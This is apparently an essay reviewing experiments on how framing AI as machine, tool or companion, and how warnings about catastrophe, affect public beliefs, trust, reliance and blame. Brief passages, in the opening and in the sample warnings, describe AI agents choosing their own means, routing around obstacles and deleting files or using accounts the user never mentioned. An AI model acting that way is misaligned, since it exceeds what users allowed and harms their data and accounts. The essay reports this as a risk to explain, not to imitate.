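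In the security tests of 2026, the testers set the goal and the Claude models chose how to pursue it. Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that many people would blame the models more than the testers. Someone who thinks that machines have no free will would be more likely to ask what the people had done, and would learn about the configuration error that had left the models online. But she would have looked for a human to blame even if nobody had made an error.

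## What the findings mean for explaining AI risk to the public

Some campaigners want people to stop thinking of AI as only a machine, while some researchers want people to think of it that way more often. Both groups hope that messages can change what people believe about machine minds and so improve their judgments. Experiments show that messages can change some of these beliefs, but hardly any have tested whether people's judgments improve.

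### Whether a message can change the beliefs

A five-minute video can lead people to attribute more of a mind to a language model, but getting them to attribute less seems harder. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on this. The first, already published in 2025 as *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, randomly assigned 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none.

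The machine video explained how a model predicts the next word in a text. The tool video covered common uses and gave tips for writing requests. The companion video told viewers that talking to a language model is like talking to a close friend who cares about them. All three had the same narrator and a similar introduction.

Participants then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, such as reasoning, having intentions and feeling tired, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly). The ratings averaged 3.37 after the companion video, 2.90 after the tool video, 2.80 after the machine video and 2.89 without a video. Only the companion video made a reliable difference. It raised ratings for thinking and for emotions by about half a point each, but not for bodily states. Some increase was to be expected, because the script described models as understanding people and showing empathy. But the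 effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers must also have drawn conclusions of their own.

The machine video didn't lower the ratings for emotions, perhaps because they already averaged below 2. That can't explain why the ratings for thinking, which were around 4.5, didn't fall either. People may not see predicting words as incompatible with reasoning, or they may already have known roughly what was in the video. The sample may also have mattered, since participants came from Prolific, where most people already deny that any AI is sentient, and 441 of the 470 had at least a bachelor's degree.

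Longer lessons don't reliably make machines seem less human either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a study of students who spent a week in programming workshops with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Afterwards they thought Alexa was more intelligent and felt closer to it, and they didn't reliably rate it as less human than before.

### Whether trust and reliance change too

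The companion video made language models seem most like a mind, but people who watched it trusted the models' output less than people who watched the tool video (4.31 compared with 4.77 on a seven-point scale). Trust in the other two groups fell in between. People who watched the machine video felt more positive about language models than people who watched no video.

To measure reliance, Chen and colleagues ran a follow-up with 604 people in August 2025. Some participants first watched a video. All of them then answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach, with help from a fictitious model called Theta that was wrong half the time. Half of Theta's right answers and half of its wrong ones contradicted themselves, for instance by stating that people can dive at a sunken city and then that the government has banned diving there.

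Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the four groups' averages differed by only about two percentage points, which was not a reliable difference. The companion video again raised ratings for thinking. People who gave models higher ratings for thinking agreed with Theta more often, much as in the population quiz, but the relationship was weak. Even if the belief caused the whole relationship, raising someone's ratings by half a point would increase agreement by roughly one and a half percentage points, which an experiment of this size would probably have missed.

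The videos did affect how people treated contradictory answers. All four groups relied on these less than on consistent ones, but agreement fell further among people who had watched the machine video (from 87% to 57%) than in the sample as a whole (from 85% to 62%). Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of a model as a machine may help people stay vigilant.

The machine video made people more cautious about relying on the model, which is the best evidence so far that such a message can change reliance. But it did not change what people believed about the model's mind, so the extra caution probably came from something else in the video. The video also explained that models choose words by probability, which is a good reason to expect mistakes.

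It is also unclear whether the caution helped people. Contradictory answers were right as often as consistent ones in this experiment, so distrusting them gave no advantage, and participants got about 45% of the questions right in either case. In ordinary use, a contradiction probably signals an unreliable answer, so the same caution might help. Participants also didn't answer the questions themselves before seeing Theta's answers, so some of their agreement with Theta may have been coincidence.

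The effect of a video may fade once people use a model. Among people who watched the companion video, those who rated models after working with Theta gave them lower ratings for thinking than those who rated them before (5.4 compared with 5.8). But Theta was unusually unreliable, and a more reliable model might have had the opposite effect.

### Changing only the wording

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) had already tested whether wording affects trust. The researchers wrote short pitches for 16 fictional products in eight pairs, such as two tutoring apps or two drones. Each product had a version in human-like language, in which it might know, decide or tell users things, and a plainer version. Across two surveys, 954 people saw one product from each pair in human-like language and the other in plain language. They then answered one or both of two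 questions: which product they would trust more for their own use, and which they thought would give better output.

When people chose a product for their own use, they picked the one with the human-like description 51% of the time, which is not reliably different from half. With nearly 5,000 choices, a preference as small as 53% would probably have shown up. People tended to prefer the human-like versions of recommendation systems and personal assistants, and in the first survey they preferred plain descriptions of drones. With so many comparisons, some of these differences may be due to chance.

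The choices show which product people preferred, but not how much they trusted it. Many participants wrote that they distrusted both products and had picked the less bad one. Since the products didn't exist, nobody could rely on them either. Still, later work also suggests that small changes in wording have little effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which a system that called itself "I" seemed no more human overall than one that called itself "the system".

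Wording might matter more for blame. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) had 122 students read about Dr. A.I., a language model that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people were hospitalized and one died after taking the advice. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error", while the other described it as something the company had designed, which generated the recommendation. Students with little experience of AI held it more responsible when the story presented it as the one acting. The analysis also suggested that this version reduced the responsibility assigned to the company.

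The evidence for either effect is weak. On average, the students rated the AI's responsibility at 50 out of 100 in one version and 49 in the other. Their average rating of the company's responsibility was about three points higher in the version reported to lower it. The reported effects appear only in a statistical model that accounts for experience with AI, and most of the students had hardly any experience with it.

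A bigger change in the description has a clearer effect. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, people assigned more responsibility to an AI described as an artist than to one described as a human artist's tool. The two descriptions differed in the role they gave the AI, though, as well as in their verbs.

### Stories about catastrophe

Making people more worried about AI would do little good if they worried about the wrong things. Some critics think talk of human extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

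*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, a second read five about its immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only their topics would differ.

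Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. One result suggested that reading about existential risk might distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of significance after correcting for the number of tests. The effect did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

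These results are strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that fear of one danger leaves less for others. They are weaker evidence about institutions, because participants rated each danger separately and could raise one rating without lowering another, while a newspaper has only one front page and a regulator has a limited staff. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds other versions of the distraction argument weak too. For example, critics say that talk of extinction has increased investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that faster development then made more people worry about extinction.

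*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want the public to press for policies that reduce AI risks. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and chose which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs and children scored highest, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

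The scores are relative, so a message could win most of its comparisons without persuading anyone to act, and the test did not require participants to sign anything. Trippenbach and colleagues also found in focus groups that people who worried about their jobs rarely connected this worry to politics and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. The researchers suggest that warnings about extinction fail partly because people avoid reminders of death, but acknowledge that they inferred this from research on other subjects.

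A message can mobilise people without teaching them anything about the risks. The themes that did best in the test are not the ones experts pick most often. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three kinds of AI risk that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (27%), concentration of power (24%) and disinformation (22%). Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about everyday harms will lead to safety testing and independent audits, which would also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. That could work even if the public never learned why a catastrophe was possible.

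*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) comes closer to measuring what people learn. Without a story, 79% of the harms participants named were worse health, loss of a service or loss of privacy. People who read stories named a wider range, and people who also discussed them named the widest. On a standard measure of diversity, the answers without a story were about as varied as if spread evenly over five kinds of harm. With a story and discussion, they were about as varied as if spread evenly over 13. But people who can name more kinds of harm may still be wrong about which are likely.

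### Three ways to describe a machine

Writers of warnings about AI can leave out mental language, for example by saying that a system's output contained the answer rather than that the system knew it. This avoids suggesting that the machine understands anything. It also removes some misleading metaphors. "Hallucination", the usual word for a false statement by a language model, suggests that the model normally perceives the world and has briefly lost touch with it. The machine video, which mostly avoided mental language, made people more careful with contradictory answers.

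Plain descriptions often leave out what makes a system dangerous. "The system processes requests" is true of a pocket calculator and of an agent that breaks into a company's computers. A reader could wrongly conclude from that description that the agent does only what people tell it to do. Plain wording doesn't always make clear who is responsible, either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that replacing "learned" with "was trained" can still obscure the developers' role. Judging by the machine video, plain language may not even reduce how much mind people see in a system.

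A writer could instead use mental language freely, since it is short and everyone understands it. It also helps people predict what a machine will do. Someone told that an agent "wants" to finish its task will rightly expect it to look for a way around obstacles. Inie and colleagues' results suggest that such words don't generally make people trust a product more.

But readers may take more from these words than the writer meant. People who watched the companion video credited language models with capacities the video never mentioned. *Rethinking personhood and agency* warns that people may also use mental language to rationalise harm, by saying that "the system decided".

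The remaining strategy is to describe functional goals. The writer says what outcome a system steers towards and what it does when something gets in the way, without claiming that it feels anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly proposes the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals with some independence but whose objectives come from people.

Functional language directly addresses the mistaken belief that a machine without felt wants can't work against anyone. The argument from instrumental convergence requires only functional language, and even many of Field's experts didn't know the term "instrumental convergence". Researchers can check a functional claim by putting an obstacle in the system's way and watching what happens.

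Writers who say that an AI system "steers towards" something, rather than "wants" it, need evidence that it behaves that way. There is good evidence that AI agents steer towards completing their tasks, but a warning that they steer towards power would need evidence of its own. The phrase is also clumsy, and readers may translate it back into "wants", particularly since steering suggests a driver. If the writer adds that the machine has no feelings, some readers may be reassured because they mistakenly think that only something with feelings would harm them. It is safer to write "whether or not it feels anything", and more accurate, since nobody knows whether it does.

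Functional language seems the best way to explain AI risk to the public, because it describes what makes a system dangerous without claiming that the system does or doesn't have feelings, a question nobody can settle. No published experiment appears to have compared the three strategies, so this conclusion rests on argument alone.

### One warning in three versions

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that can work with a customer's files and online accounts. The three warnings below contain the same facts and advice.

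| Strategy | Warning |
|---|---|
| No mental language | This program completes tasks by running a series of commands. When one command fails, the program runs others, which may delete files or use accounts you didn't mention. Limit its access before you start. |
| Free mental language | This assistant wants to finish the task you give it. If something stops it, it will think of another way, and it may decide to delete files or use accounts you didn't mention. Limit its access before you start. |
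| Functional goals | This system steers towards finishing the task you give it, whether or not it feels anything. If something blocks one route, it tends to find another, which may involve deleting files or using accounts you didn't mention. Limit its access before you start. |

Nobody has tested these particular warnings. In the next table, "tested" means researchers have tried a similar change in a message, and "untested" means the prediction is only inferred from other findings.

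| Judgment | No mental language | Free mental language | Functional goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the agent | Little change overall, but more caution when its answers contradict themselves (tested, with a video) | Little change overall (tested, with a video) | Little change overall (untested) |
| Perceived risk | Lowest of the three, if readers assume that a program can't act on its own (untested) | Slightly higher, if "wants" and "decide" make the agent seem autonomous (untested) | Slightly higher, if readers notice that the agent finds its own route (untested) |
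| Blame if the agent deletes files | Slightly less for the agent (tested, with weak results) | Slightly more for the agent and perhaps less for the company (tested, with weak results) | Somewhere in between (untested) |

The predictions about perceived risk are untested. Pauketat and colleagues found that describing an AI as autonomous makes people see slightly more harm in AI, but their descriptions changed what the machine did. Because all three warnings describe the same behaviour, any differences in perceived risk between them would probably be smaller.

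Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed an AI far more when it chose its own means. The agent can do that in all three versions of the warning, so all three may make readers more inclined to blame it. The choice between "runs others" and "decides" probably matters little by comparison.

The advice at the end to limit the agent's access may do more good than anything else in the warning, because following it makes a customer safer whether she thinks of the agent as a program, a colleague or something in between. A writer with room for only one sentence should probably keep this advice.

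### When a message improves one judgment and worsens another

If the functional warning works, a customer who thought software does only what people tell it to do will realise that the agent picks its own steps, and she will understand the danger better. But she may also think the agent is more intelligent than she had supposed, and in the population quiz, people who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took more of its advice. If the agent later deletes a colleague's files, she may blame the agent more and the company less. In court, where an AI can't be held at fault, some of that blame could shift to the colleague who lost the files.

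The plain warning, by contrast, might keep her attention on the people behind the agent, which is useful if the company skipped its safety tests. But it might also lead her to underestimate what the agent can do on its own, or to blame whichever employee happened to be using it.

A writer could try to avoid the trade-off by adding a sentence about who is responsible, such as "The company chose the agent's default permissions." Carro and Lagnado's participants held a developer responsible when the story described what the developer had done wrong. Nobody has tested whether one such sentence in a warning would be enough, and each addition makes customers less likely to read to the end.

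A warning can also persuade people without making them more accurate. In an invented example, people decide whether to give AI agents access to their files. Some agents are careful and stop when something seems wrong, while others are reckless and carry on. The table shows how many of each kind people refuse and the resulting sensitivity, which measures how well people tell the two kinds apart.

| | Careful agents refused | Reckless agents refused | Sensitivity |
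|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 30% | 50% | 0.52 |
| After a frightening warning | 50% | 70% | 0.52 |
| After an informative warning | 30% | 70% | 1.05 |

The frightening warning raises people's suspicion of careful and reckless agents equally. It might still do good if most agents were reckless, or if a reckless one could do enormous damage. The informative warning produces fewer refusals in total, but it helps people refuse reckless agents rather than careful ones. The frightening warning therefore looks more effective if researchers measure only how often people refuse.

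Researchers can distinguish the two only by showing people both kinds of agent, which the message experiments so far have not done. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, and Trippenbach and colleagues measured which messages people thought would move them to act. Chen and colleagues came closest, because Theta was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. But they deliberately chose questions that few people could answer, and did not test whether any of the videos helped participants tell Theta's right answers from its wrong ones.
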